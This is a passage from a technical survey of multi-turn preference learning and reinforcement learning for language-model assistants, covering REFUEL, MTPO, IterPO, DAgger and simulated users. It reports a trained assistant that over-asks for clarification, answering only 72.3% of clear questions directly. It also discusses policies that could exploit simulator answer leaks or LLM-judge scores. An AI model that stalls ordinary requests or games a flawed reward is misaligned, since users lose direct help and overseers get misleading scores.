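These experiments used fresh attempts, but a fixed log has the same imbalance if every row counts equally. Multi-turn DPO has a similar imbalance even without splitting, because its loss adds up log-ratios over turns. If training shifts the log-probability of each reply by 0.05, the 14 replies in the successful run contribute 0.7 to the difference between the runs, and the 50 replies in the failed run contribute 2.5. Training can therefore lower the loss mostly by making the long failure slightly less likely at every turn, without the model learning much from the success. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' finding that ordinary DPO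 got rapidly worse as the losing runs grew longer, while DMPO did not.

How much DMPO corrects the imbalance depends on $\gamma$. With $\gamma$ close to 1, its weights add up to about 7.5 for the 14-turn success and 25.5 for the 50-turn failure, which barely reduces the imbalance. With $\gamma = 0.5$, both totals are about 2, but nearly all the weight falls on the first few turns.

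## Training on conversations the current model produces

Logged conversations record how one policy behaved, but training soon changes that policy. The current model can instead hold new conversations during training, so that it practises on histories containing its own replies. Something must then respond to it at every turn. A coding agent can run its commands in a copy of the software, but a chatbot needs a user, and real users won't take part in thousands of training runs. Training methods differ mainly in how much they require of whatever takes the user's place.

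### REFUEL and the shared history

REFUEL, the algorithm of Gao and colleagues, needs a user who can go back to an earlier point in a conversation and respond again. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy $\pi_t$ talks with the user until the conversation ends.
2. The method picks a turn $h$ at random and returns to the history $s_h$.
3. The policy writes a second reply there, $y_h'$, and continues to the end again.
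4. A reward model scores the two complete conversations, giving $R$ and $R'$.
5. After collecting many such pairs, the method fits a new policy to them by least squares.

The loss comes from a problem much like the one behind DPO. The Q-value takes the place of the reward, and the penalty keeps the policy near the previous round's policy instead of a fixed reference. With a step size $\eta$, the exact solution is

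$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid s)\,e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t}(s,y)}}{Z(s)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Q^{\pi_t}(s,y) = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} + \log Z(s)\right).$$

Both replies follow the same history, so $\log Z(s)$ cancels when we subtract one Q-value from the other. Nobody knows the Q-values themselves, but $R - R'$ equals their difference on average, and a least-squares fit approaches the average of its targets. REFUEL therefore minimises

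$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h \mid s_h)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_h' \mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h' \mid s_h)}\right) - (R - R')\right)^2\right].$$

In the support example, asking a question has a Q-value 0.3 higher than guessing. With $\eta = 1$, one exact update multiplies the odds of asking by $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$, so an assistant that asked half the time now asks 57% of the time. The next round starts from 57%, and ten rounds with the same gap would reach 95%. But the gap is measured again each round, and it grows as the assistant gets better at using the answers.

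The squared loss also handles the disk-space example correctly. Deleting the folder at once and checking it first have the same average reward, so the average target is zero. REFUEL therefore leaves the agent's rate of immediate deletion at 50%, whereas trajectory-level DPO raised it to 66%. This depends on the reward model accurately scoring the harm of losing the file.

Gao and colleagues prove a guarantee for the method. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error of the fit on the current policy's own histories. After $T$ rounds, at least one of the policies along the way satisfies

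$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \;\le\; O\!\left(H\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s\,C_y\,\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\pi^*$ is any policy that the training data cover. The coverage condition is that two ratios stay finite. $C_s$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi^*$ reaches some history and how often a training policy reaches it, and $C_y$ is the same ratio for single replies. Suppose $\pi^*$ makes a particular choice at each of eight turns and the training policies make each choice half the time. Then $C_s = 2^7 = 128$ and $C_y = 2$, and the error term grows by a factor of $\sqrt{256} = 16$.

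If the training policies never try something that $\pi^*$ does, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee gives no useful bound. Training on fresh conversations removes the mismatch between training and use, but it doesn't make a policy explore. An assistant that never offers to take control of the customer's screen won't learn whether the offer would help, however many conversations it has.

Coverage can still improve by itself during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves this for single replies to fixed prompts. Each update moves the policy towards the target, so the next batch contains more of the replies that matter. If the batches are large enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor every round. In the worst case, a learner that only sees comparisons from the starting policy needs four times as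 much data to halve its error. The proof assumes that the policy can't influence the prompts, so it supports using fresh data in general but doesn't extend to conversations.

### Own histories against logged ones

The best evidence on whether a model's own histories help comes from an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who changed the training data one step at a time. They trained Llama-3-8B on conversations of up to five turns that opened with prompts from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks. Llama-3.1-70B played the user, and a reward model supplied the preferences. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's conversations with the untrained model's on 500 test prompts. The first three rows of the table use REBEL, a single-turn method with the same squared loss as REFUEL.

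| Training data | Average win rate | Turn 1 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged last replies to logged histories | 46.7% | 51.6% | 42.2% |
| Fresh last replies to logged histories | 51.5% | 60.0% | 48.4% |
| Fresh last replies to the model's own histories | 54.2% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| REFUEL after two iterations (own histories, any turn, scored at the end) | 56.6% | 55.2% | 58.6% |

Training on the log alone left the model slightly worse than it started. Replacing the logged histories with ones the model generated itself raised the win rate by 2.7 points on average. The win rate fell by 4.8 points at the first turn but rose by 9.4 at the fifth, where context shift should do the most harm. A win rate from 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2 points, so one such gap is weak evidence. Gao and colleagues also found gains when they made the same change with DPO (2.0 points on average) and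 with RLOO, a policy-gradient method (3.7 points).

Another variant trained replies at any turn and scored them by the final result, but started from logged histories. It averaged 54.2%, 2.7 points more than training only the last reply on the same histories. REFUEL, which also uses the model's own histories, gained another 2.5 points. Context shift and credit for later turns therefore look like separate problems.

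In a second experiment, the users' questions were taken unchanged from existing dialogues, so the assistant's replies could change its own context but not what the users asked. On UltraInteract, REFUEL won 79.6% of comparisons, against 73.4% for last-reply training on the model's own histories and 70.4% for the same training on logged histories. The any-turn variant with logged histories won only 34.4%, so its gain in the first experiment isn't dependable. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, all four methods won between 78.6% and 82.8%, with REFUEL highest.

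The 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL also beat Llama-3.1-70B late in the simulated conversations, by 57.2% to 53.0% at the fourth turn and 58.6% to 55.4% at the fifth, though the larger model had the higher average. Training and testing used the same simulated user, so some of REFUEL's gain may come from learning that user's habits.

### MTPO and preferences that go in circles

REFUEL needs a numerical score for each conversation, but preferences don't always fit on a single scale. Suppose raters prefer lectures to exercises, exercises to discussion, and discussion to lectures, each 70% of the time. No reward function can reproduce these preferences, because discussion would have to score both lower and higher than lectures. If the data contained few comparisons between discussion and lectures, a Bradley–Terry model would give lectures the highest reward. A teacher trained on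 that reward would lose 70% of comparisons with a teacher who led discussions.

MTPO, which Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to be preferred by the rater. In the example, the equilibrium policy uses each teaching style a third of the time and wins half of its comparisons against any opponent. MTPO also penalises both policies for moving away from the reference policy, which makes the equilibrium unique.

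To train individual replies, the method needs a Q-value based on preferences:

$$Q_h(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\Big[P(\tau \succ \pi_t) - \beta\sum_{i \ge h} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_i)\big) \;\Big|\; s_h, y_h\Big].$$

Here $P(\tau \succ \pi_t)$ is the probability that raters prefer the finished conversation $\tau$ to a new one by the current policy. The new conversation starts from the opening message and need not pass through $s_h$. MTPO can therefore learn that some histories are worse places to be than others, which comparisons within a single history cannot reveal. The update is

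$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\beta\eta}\;\pi_t(y \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\;e^{\eta Q_h(s,y)}.$$

Each round makes replies that tend to beat the current policy more likely, while pulling the policy back towards the reference. Shani and colleagues prove that the distance to the equilibrium is at most a constant divided by the number of rounds, if the learner can store a separate probability for every reply in every context and knows the Q-values exactly. Their language-model version approximates this method with policy gradients and a second network that estimates values.

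They tested it in Education Dialogue, the simulated teaching task from the section on choosing comparisons. Each student prefers a way of learning, such as class discussion, and the teacher prefers a way of teaching, such as lecturing. The teacher doesn't know the student's preference at the start, so it has to notice that preference and adapt. Google's Gemini wrote the original dialogues, and the researchers fine-tuned small T5 language models on them to play both parts.

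With a small model as judge, MTPO won 56.7% of comparisons against a policy trained on a reward model for whole conversations. A variant that draws its training conversations from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy won 58.8%. When Gemini was the judge, the variant won 71.2% with 770-million-parameter models and 86.1% with 3-billion-parameter ones. Gemini had also supplied the training preferences, so these figures measure how well the teacher model learned Gemini's preferences, not how much any student learned.

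Seeking an equilibrium didn't make up for poor labels. When both methods learned from preferences over single replies, the equilibrium method won only 37% of comparisons against the reward-model method. Shani and colleagues suspect that optimizing an inaccurate preference model moved it further from the reference policy.

Circular preferences are probably not the whole reason for MTPO's advantage either. In Car Dealer, where the model tries to sell a car for a high price, the researchers computed preferences from the sale price with the Bradley–Terry formula, so they could not be circular. MTPO still reached an average reward of 58.6, compared with 53.2 for the reward-model method and 58.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning on the price, possibly because MTPO keeps comparing conversations with those of the current policy, while a fixed reward model reflects the policy that produced its data.

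MTPO never has to return to an earlier point in a conversation. But it needs two complete new conversations for every opening message it trains on, so a user must be available throughout training.

### IterPO and learning between deployments

A company with a live product already has users, but it can't call on them in the middle of a training run. It deploys a model, collects conversations for days or weeks, retrains, and deploys again. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, designed a method called IterPO for this cycle:

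1. Deploy the current policy $\pi$ and log complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. Train a network $\hat Q$ to predict the final outcome from a history and the reply to it.
3. Freeze $\hat Q$ and use it as the reward model in ordinary single-turn GRPO, where it scores new replies to the logged histories.
4. Deploy the new policy $\pi'$ and repeat.

The third step needs no user, because $\hat Q$ already includes a prediction of how the rest of the conversation will go. It works for the same reason as the policy improvement theorem. If, in every history, the new policy's replies have an average Q-value at least as high as the old policy's, then having the new policy write the first reply and the old policy write the rest can't make the expected outcome worse. Having the new policy write the second reply too can't make it worse either, and the same holds for each later reply until the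 new policy writes them all.

The weak point is the estimate $\hat Q$. Jiang and colleagues show that if it is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ everywhere, even perfect optimisation against it could lower the expected return by up to $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ discounts later turns. With $\gamma = 0.9$, as in their experiments, the bound is $20\epsilon$, so an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.2. The error limit has to hold for replies the old policy never gave, and a log contains little evidence about those, especially if the old policy nearly always replies the same way.

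One proposed remedy is to have the deployed model vary its tone, length or style at random. The log then comes from a different policy than the one under evaluation, which makes the Q-values harder to estimate. Some context shift also remains within each round, because GRPO trains on the old policy's histories until the next deployment produces new ones.

The experiments used six negotiation games between two copies of Qwen-2.5-7B, only one of which was trained. Each of four rounds produced 400 conversations. The score is the value of the final deal to the trained agent, multiplied by 0.9 for every turn after the first, so a deal worth 1 scores 0.59 if it closes on the sixth turn. The myopic baseline runs GRPO on each turn as if nothing came after it. KTO labels every reply in a conversation good if the conversation ended in agreement and bad otherwise. ArCHer also learns Q-values for whole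 replies, but by a more complicated procedure.

| Game | Before training | Myopic GRPO | KTO | ArCHer | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist (price of an item) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum (splitting money) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal (dividing objects) | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo (dividing camping supplies) | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
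| Job Interview (five issues) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Alliance (five issues) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

IterPO came first in five games and led most clearly where the parties had several things to trade. The myopic baseline nearly tied with it on Craigslist. The parties there negotiate only a price, and more than 95% of negotiations ended in agreement after the first round of training, so planning ahead may not have helped much. In CaSiNo, IterPO lost clearly to KTO and ArCHer. Supplies in that game are worth 5, 4 or 3 points each, so most even splits earn similar scores, and a method that rewards only reaching an agreement loses few points.

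Conversations became shorter, which raises the discounted score, but the deals also improved in all six games. In Deal or No Deal and Job Interview, the trained agents revealed their own priorities less often and used more of what the other side disclosed. They also learned to concede on issues they cared little about in exchange for gains on others. The reward counted only the trained agent's side of the deal, and nobody had taught it these tactics.

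IterPO needs enough early successes to learn from, because a policy that never reaches a deal produces a log full of zeros. Performance also levelled off or slipped in some later rounds, so the researchers kept each method's best policy from the four rounds. No simulated user took part in training, but a model played the other side when the logs were collected. The results show that the method can learn from batches of logs, but not yet how well it works with real customers.

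### Letting an expert correct the learner

A stronger model or a skilled person, when available, can correct the learner on the learner's own histories, as in DAgger. In the original method, the learner and the expert take turns at random, and the expert gives its preferred action in every context they visit, including those where the learner acted. The learner then trains on all the expert's answers so far. Over the rounds, the expert acts less often, until the histories are almost entirely the learner's own.

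*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, by Li and colleagues, applied this to coding agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using a 30-billion-parameter model as the expert. The table shows the share of 466 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified that each agent solved.

| Training | 4B agent | 8B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Imitating the expert's own runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
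| On-policy distillation (the agent acts alone and learns to match the expert's token probabilities) | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| The agent starts and the expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger (the two take turns) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The agents that trained only on their own histories did worse than those that shared the work with the expert. A weak agent often makes mistakes within a few turns that even the expert can't recover from, so the expert's later advice is about situations that are already lost. Early in training, after about 3,000 samples, the 4-billion-parameter agent solved 20% of a 100-task subset with DAgger and 13% with on-policy distillation. The agents trained with GRPO reached 11.6% and 8.2%, hardly better than the untrained agents, but GRPO trained on only 293 tasks, while the other methods had 2,338.

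In DAgger, the expert's advice is hard to check, because the run often continues with the learner's action instead. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, let the expert finish the task so that the result can be tested. The learner starts work on a software bug, and after a random number of turns, up to 30, the expert takes over without being told of the switch. They keep the run only if the final code passes every test, and they mask the learner's turns so that training imitates only the expert's.

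The 32-billion-parameter student solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified before this training. With another 3,000 complete expert runs, it reached 36.0%. It reached 39.0% with a mixture of 961 corrected runs and 961 expert runs, and 40.0% with 961 corrected runs and 2,000 expert runs. In the fairest comparison, between datasets of about the same size, the student trained on the 1,922 mixed runs solved 23 more of the 500 problems than the one trained on 2,000 expert runs.

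A model's own text can be useful as context but harmful to imitate. When the student's turns were not masked, the larger model's score fell from 40.0% to 31.8%, which erased almost the whole gain. Training on the student's complete runs also made the 32-billion-parameter model much worse, even though every run had passed its tests. An agent can read the same file twenty times and still fix the bug, and imitation then reinforces the repetition. Lauffer and colleagues removed such runs with a simple filter, and leaving them in lowered the score to 36.4%.

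They also tested when the expert should take over. Training on runs with a switch in the first six turns gave 31.0%, and later switches gave 32.4% and 32.6%. The largest gap, eight problems out of 500, is too small to show that switching later is better. It does fit their measurements on ten tasks, where the difference between student and expert histories rose sharply between turns 10 and 30 and kept rising after that.

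Both methods teach by demonstration, but their data could also be used for preference learning. The student's and the expert's next actions in the same history form a shared-prefix pair, like those in Agentic-DPO, except that the history contains the student's own mistakes.

### Agents that write their own memory

Long tasks produce more text than a model can read at once, so many agents periodically summarise what has happened and continue with the summary in place of the full history. The agent has then written most of its later context itself. If a support agent's summary omits that the customer has already reset the password, the agent may suggest a reset again twenty turns later, and nothing in its context will show the mistake.

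Summary quality matters a good deal. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the same coding model on SWE-bench Verified and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The share of problems solved ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%. The summary prompt also asks for plausible next steps, so a stronger summariser may have helped partly by giving advice.

In their training method, one model writes both the actions and the summaries, and the final result of the task serves as the reward for both. This raises a problem of timing. Their algorithm normally lets credit fade with the number of tokens between an action and the reward. But training handles each stretch between summaries separately, and if the reward sits at the end of every stretch, an early summary looks as if it came just before the task was solved. Li and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the learning signal in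 stretch $s$ by

$$(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}},$$

where $N_{>s}$ is the number of tokens the model wrote afterwards and $\gamma\lambda$ is the rate at which credit fades per token. If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9999 and 20,000 tokens follow, an early summary keeps about 14% of its uncorrected signal.

With this training, the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air solved 66.4% of a 200-problem sample, 6.6 points more than the original model using summaries. A smaller model gained 5.5 points, reaching 56.0%. The gains reflect both better actions and better summaries. Z.AI, where the lead researchers were interns, later used the method in training GLM-5.2.

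In *FoldAct*, Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) worry that summaries get too little of the training signal. If summaries make up 10% of an agent's text, they receive about 10% of the signal, although everything afterwards depends on them. FoldAct therefore gives summaries a separate loss and their own rewards. A summary written before the agent has found any information loses 0.2 points, and a summary used in a successful run gets a 0.2-point bonus. Good and poor summaries in the same successful run still get the same bonus.

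In sequential decision theory, an agent's actions routinely change what it observes next, and a self-written summary is an action with an unusually large effect. Shao and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they describe such summaries as breaking a basic assumption of reinforcement learning, that an agent's observations don't depend on its policy.

FoldAct also trains the model to act on a summary as it would have acted on the full history, by penalising the KL divergence between its output distributions in the two cases. This raised the F1 score from 34.9 to 38.5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, but on PopQA, whose questions are simpler, it fell from 33.3 to 32.9. The penalty could do harm if the full history contains many errors, since a good summary would leave them out and the model should then act differently.

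Other methods aim to provide a more precise signal than the final result. *MaxIM* (2026) trains a separate summariser for a frozen agent and rewards each summary update for the useful information it keeps. In *Self-Credit* (2026), the agent ends each summary with a list of the decisive turns, usually two to five, and training uses the list to assign credit. If the list is invalid, the whole run gets no reward. Because the agent writes these lists, their accuracy depends on how well it can identify the turns that led to its success.

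A developer whose environment allows resets could measure the value of a summary more directly by writing two summaries of the same history, continuing from each, and subtracting one final reward from the other. The shared-prefix identity covers this case because a summary is an action like any other. Each comparison would require two rollouts of the rest of the task.

The methods make quite different demands on a developer:

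| Method | What has to respond during training | What the model learns from | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL | A user or environment that can restart from an earlier history | Scores for two continuations of one history | A reward model for whole conversations |
| MTPO | A user for two complete conversations per opening message | Preferences between whole conversations | A preference model and a value network |
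| IterPO | Nothing between deployments | Final outcomes of logged conversations | Some early successes and varied replies in the log |
| DAgger | An environment in which learner and expert take turns | The expert's action in every context they visit | An expert available at every turn |
| On-policy expert corrections | An environment for runs that the student starts and the expert finishes | The expert's turns in successful runs | Automatic tests, masking and a filter for repetition |
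| CompactionRL | An environment for long tasks | The final result, shared between actions and summaries | A value network and a correction for timing |

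## Using simulated users in training

Unlike a coding agent, which can practise on real tools, a chatbot needs someone to talk to during training, and people are too slow and expensive. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid people to hold 909 conversations with assistants, which took more than 20 minutes each on average. A tutoring session with a person cost $5.33, compared with 2 to 9 cents with a simulated student. Wang and colleagues, who proved the limit on context shift, used about 82,000 conversations to train one mathematics assistant for ten steps. At those rates, using people would have cost about $437,000 and taken 27,000 hours.

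IterPO avoids the problem by waiting for conversations from the next deployment, but REFUEL and many other methods train against a simulated user.

### Kinds of simulated user

The easiest way to simulate a user is to give a general-purpose model a goal and prompt it to behave like a customer, which requires no human data. But these models are trained to be good assistants, and *Flipping the Dialogue*, a 2025 study of user simulators, argues that this makes them too cooperative and well organised to resemble real users.

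A developer with real conversations can instead fine-tune a model on the user's side of them. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this with about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. Another model first summarised what each user wanted. The simulator then learned to predict the user's next message from that goal and the conversation so far, with the assistant's text masked from the loss. Each conversation ended with a marker, so the simulator learned when people leave. A simulator fitted to logs can also help estimate a new policy's value before deployment.

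The remaining option is to replay the user's messages from a stored conversation in their original order, whatever the assistant says. REFUEL's second experiment did this. A person wrote every message, but the messages may not fit the new conversation. If the original support assistant recommended a password reset, the customer's next message might be "I tried that and it didn't work." A new assistant that asks which error appears would get that message instead of an answer, so training would undervalue the question. Replay works better when the user's messages don't depend on the assistant's earlier replies.

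### How simulator errors accumulate

Wang and colleagues prove a second limit, on how far a simulator can misjudge a policy. Let $T$ describe how real users respond and $\hat T$ how the simulated user responds. The simulator's error at turn $h$ is

$$\delta_h = \mathbb{E}_{(s,y)}\big\|T(\cdot\mid s,y) - \hat T(\cdot\mid s,y)\big\|_1,$$

averaged over the contexts and replies that occur when the policy talks with real people. For any fixed policy $\pi$,

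$$|J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi) - J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; R_{\max}\sum_{i=1}^{H}(H-i+1)\,\delta_i.$$

The proof follows the one for policy deviations, except that the policy stays the same and the users differ. The gap between real and simulated histories widens by at most $\delta_h$ at each turn, so an unrealistic early message can affect everything after it.

With ten turns, an error of 0.02 at each, and a single final reward between 0 and 1, a policy's simulated result can differ from its real one by at most 0.2. The simulator could overstate the new policy's result by 0.2 and understate the old one's by 0.2, so only a simulated gain above 0.4 would guarantee a real gain. Overstating the new policy's result is the more likely error, because training searches for the policy that scores best with the simulator.

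The theorem assumes that real and simulated conversations open with the same messages. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the simulator also writes the opening message, which adds a mismatch.

In practice, the limit is usually too loose to certify a simulator. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that distinguished people's shopping conversations from simulated ones with 99% accuracy. When the two kinds are equally common, the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\|p-q\|_1$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions of conversations. The distance $\|p-q\|_1$ is therefore at least 1.96 out of a maximum of 2, and at that distance the theorem rules out almost nothing. A simple classifier that used only single words and word pairs reached 92%, so much of the difference is in wording. Wording may not affect whether customers find what they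 want, so a developer needs to measure the behaviour that changes outcomes.

### The Calibrated Interactive RL experiments

Wang and colleagues tested both theorems with their method, Calibrated Interactive RL, which fine-tunes the simulator before training the policy against it. The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model simulated the user. In MATH-Chat, the user brings a difficult mathematics problem. In MediumDocEdit-Chat, the user wants an article. BLEU, scored from 0 to 100, measures how closely the final text matches a target article. Conversations ran for up to seven exchanges, and only the final answer or document earned a reward. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs on 200 test problems per task.

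| Training | MATH-Chat accuracy | Document editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Stored histories | 85.0% ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Prompted simulator | 89.3% ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 91.5% ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

The mathematics scores rise in the order the theorems suggest, but the 2.2-point gap between the prompted and fine-tuned simulators is smaller than the variation in the prompted simulator's results. On editing, the fine-tuned simulator's lead over stored histories is also within the variation between runs. The clearest difference is that the prompted simulator lowered the editing score by 6.1 points. The assistant also became wordier, going from 2,470 tokens per conversation before training to about 4,000.

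Wang and colleagues blame prompted simulators that accept bad work or leak the correct answer, but they don't report how often either happens. In these experiments, approval alone could not have earned a reward, because the score compared the final document with the target. Accepting a poor draft could still have ended a conversation before the assistant had to improve it. A leak could have raised the reward directly, since the simulator's prompt contained the target. A policy that learned to draw the target out of the user would then do badly with users who didn't reveal it. This explanation is incomplete, because leaks should also have hurt performance in mathematics, where accuracy rose. Counting how often the simulated user's messages contained parts of the target would test it.

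The fine-tuned simulator learned from Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, rather than from people. Qwen3-235B was prompted to play the user in the simulator's training data, which consisted of 1,860 mathematics conversations and 16,028 editing conversations. It also played the user in the final test and judged the mathematics answers. The experiment therefore shows that training against an imitation of the test user helps. This fits the theorem if Qwen3-235B is treated as the real user, but it provides little evidence about how the assistant would do with people.

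### CollabLLM and its test with people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, trained their assistant against a prompted simulator but did test it with people. For each possible reply, GPT-4o-mini plays the user for the next few exchanges, and the method scores the resulting conversation. The score adds task success to a language model's rating of engagement and subtracts a penalty for length. The average score over several continuations estimates the reply's Q-value, but only over a fixed number of exchanges. Looking two exchanges ahead balanced quality and computation well. The method then pairs high-scoring replies with low-scoring ones for DPO, or uses the score as the reward in online reinforcement learning.

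In simulated tests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with the online DPO version improved from 32.2 to 36.8 on document editing, from 9.3% to 13.0% on coding problems and from 11.0% to 16.5% on mathematics. Without this training, prompting the model to ask more questions raised the scores to 35.0, 11.0% and 12.5%.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of these three assistants, over at least eight turns. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained model. Ratings of the untrained model declined between turns 6 and 9, while CollabLLM's ratings rose over the conversation. This is good evidence that training with a prompted simulator can help real users, but we can't tell from this study how much of the improvement came from the simulator and how much from the reward.

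The assistant also learned to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it did so for 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3%, but it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, down from 90.4%. Some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given. Training with a simulated user who patiently answers every question does little to discourage unnecessary ones.

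Wang and colleagues found almost no benefit from training their Gemma model with CollabLLM. The trained model scored 82.3% on MATH-Chat and 33.1 on editing. However, they reproduced only the version of CollabLLM that trains on a fixed dataset, and the online DPO version did better on all three tasks in Wu and colleagues' tests.

### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues isolated the simulator's effect by training a 3-billion-parameter assistant several times with the same algorithm and judges, changing only the simulated user. All the simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter base model. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the untrained one on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. It also gives the scores (0 to 100) that language-model judges gave each assistant in conversations with two of the simulators.

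| Simulator in training | Win rate on WildBench | Score with prompted user | Score with fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Prompted | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Prompted, with real opening messages | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| The same, with varied personalities | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

All four trained assistants looked about equally good with the prompted user but differed clearly with the fine-tuned user. In a closer comparison, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator and real opening messages fell further behind as conversations with the fine-tuned user went on, which is consistent with simulator errors compounding. A larger base model made the fine-tuned simulator more useful for training but brought no significant gain for the prompted one, perhaps because a more capable model writes more fluently without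 behaving more like a user.

In one study, 283 people compared pairs of assistants while writing a blog post, story or personal statement. The assistant trained with the basic prompted simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the prompted simulator. At each turn, both assistants continued from the reply the participant preferred, so each assistant's history included replies the other had written. The study therefore probably understates any benefit that builds up when a model continues from its own replies.

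The basic prompted simulator had the same instructions as CollabLLM's simulator, but only CollabLLM helped people. The two studies differ in assistant size, reward and how people rated the results, so prompted simulators may work only in some set-ups.

Even with the fine-tuned simulator as the user, the assistant trained on the prompted simulator scored 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people in the writing study saw no difference. This misleading result may be partly due to the judges, because training had optimised the assistant for scores from language-model judges, and a realistic simulated user doesn't correct a faulty reward.

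### How simulated users differ from people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The same agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks with people and on up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, while GPT-4o, playing the customer, did so in 1%. Simulated customers also tended to give all their details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong.

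Better prompts have not made simulated users match real ones. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had studied, some of its behaviors improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *AutoSim* (2026), a study of conversational search, reports that simulated users wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Rewriting the prompt changed such averages, but a classifier could still easily identify the simulated sessions.

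Fine-tuning on human conversations doesn't guarantee realism either. Zhou and colleagues tested four models specialised in imitating users or human conversation, and the agent did worse with all four than with real people. They attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role instructions. One model sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Open-ended chats may be poor preparation for playing a customer who wants to change a booking, so the training conversations should resemble the intended use.

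An average can also hide differences between users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were least reliable for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. The simulations also underestimated the agent's performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. An assistant trained on such simulations could improve on average while serving some groups poorly.

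More detailed user descriptions can improve simulators. Dou and colleagues gave simulators profiles of real users, covering traits such as message length and how they ask for clarification. The correlation between simulated and human ratings of assistants rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for mathematics tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for document writing. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks. The simulators reproduced some patterns of real behaviour, missed others and added some that real users don't show, leaving a large gap overall. Combining pairs of simulators with complementary behaviour was a first step towards closing it.

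### Validating a simulator

Small differences in behaviour can reverse which policy is better. In the support example, asking a question solves 80% of problems and guessing solves 50%, if every customer answers the question. Now suppose that 40% of real customers leave when the assistant asks. Asking then solves only $0.6 \times 0.8 = 48\%$ of problems, so guessing is slightly better. A simulator whose customers never leave would train the assistant to ask anyway. The following procedure would catch this kind of error:

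1. Set aside some real conversations before building the simulator, and keep all of each person's conversations on the same side of the split.
2. Run the simulator from the opening messages of the held-out conversations, with the same assistant that produced them. At each turn, compare how often real and simulated users reject a reply, ask for clarification or leave.
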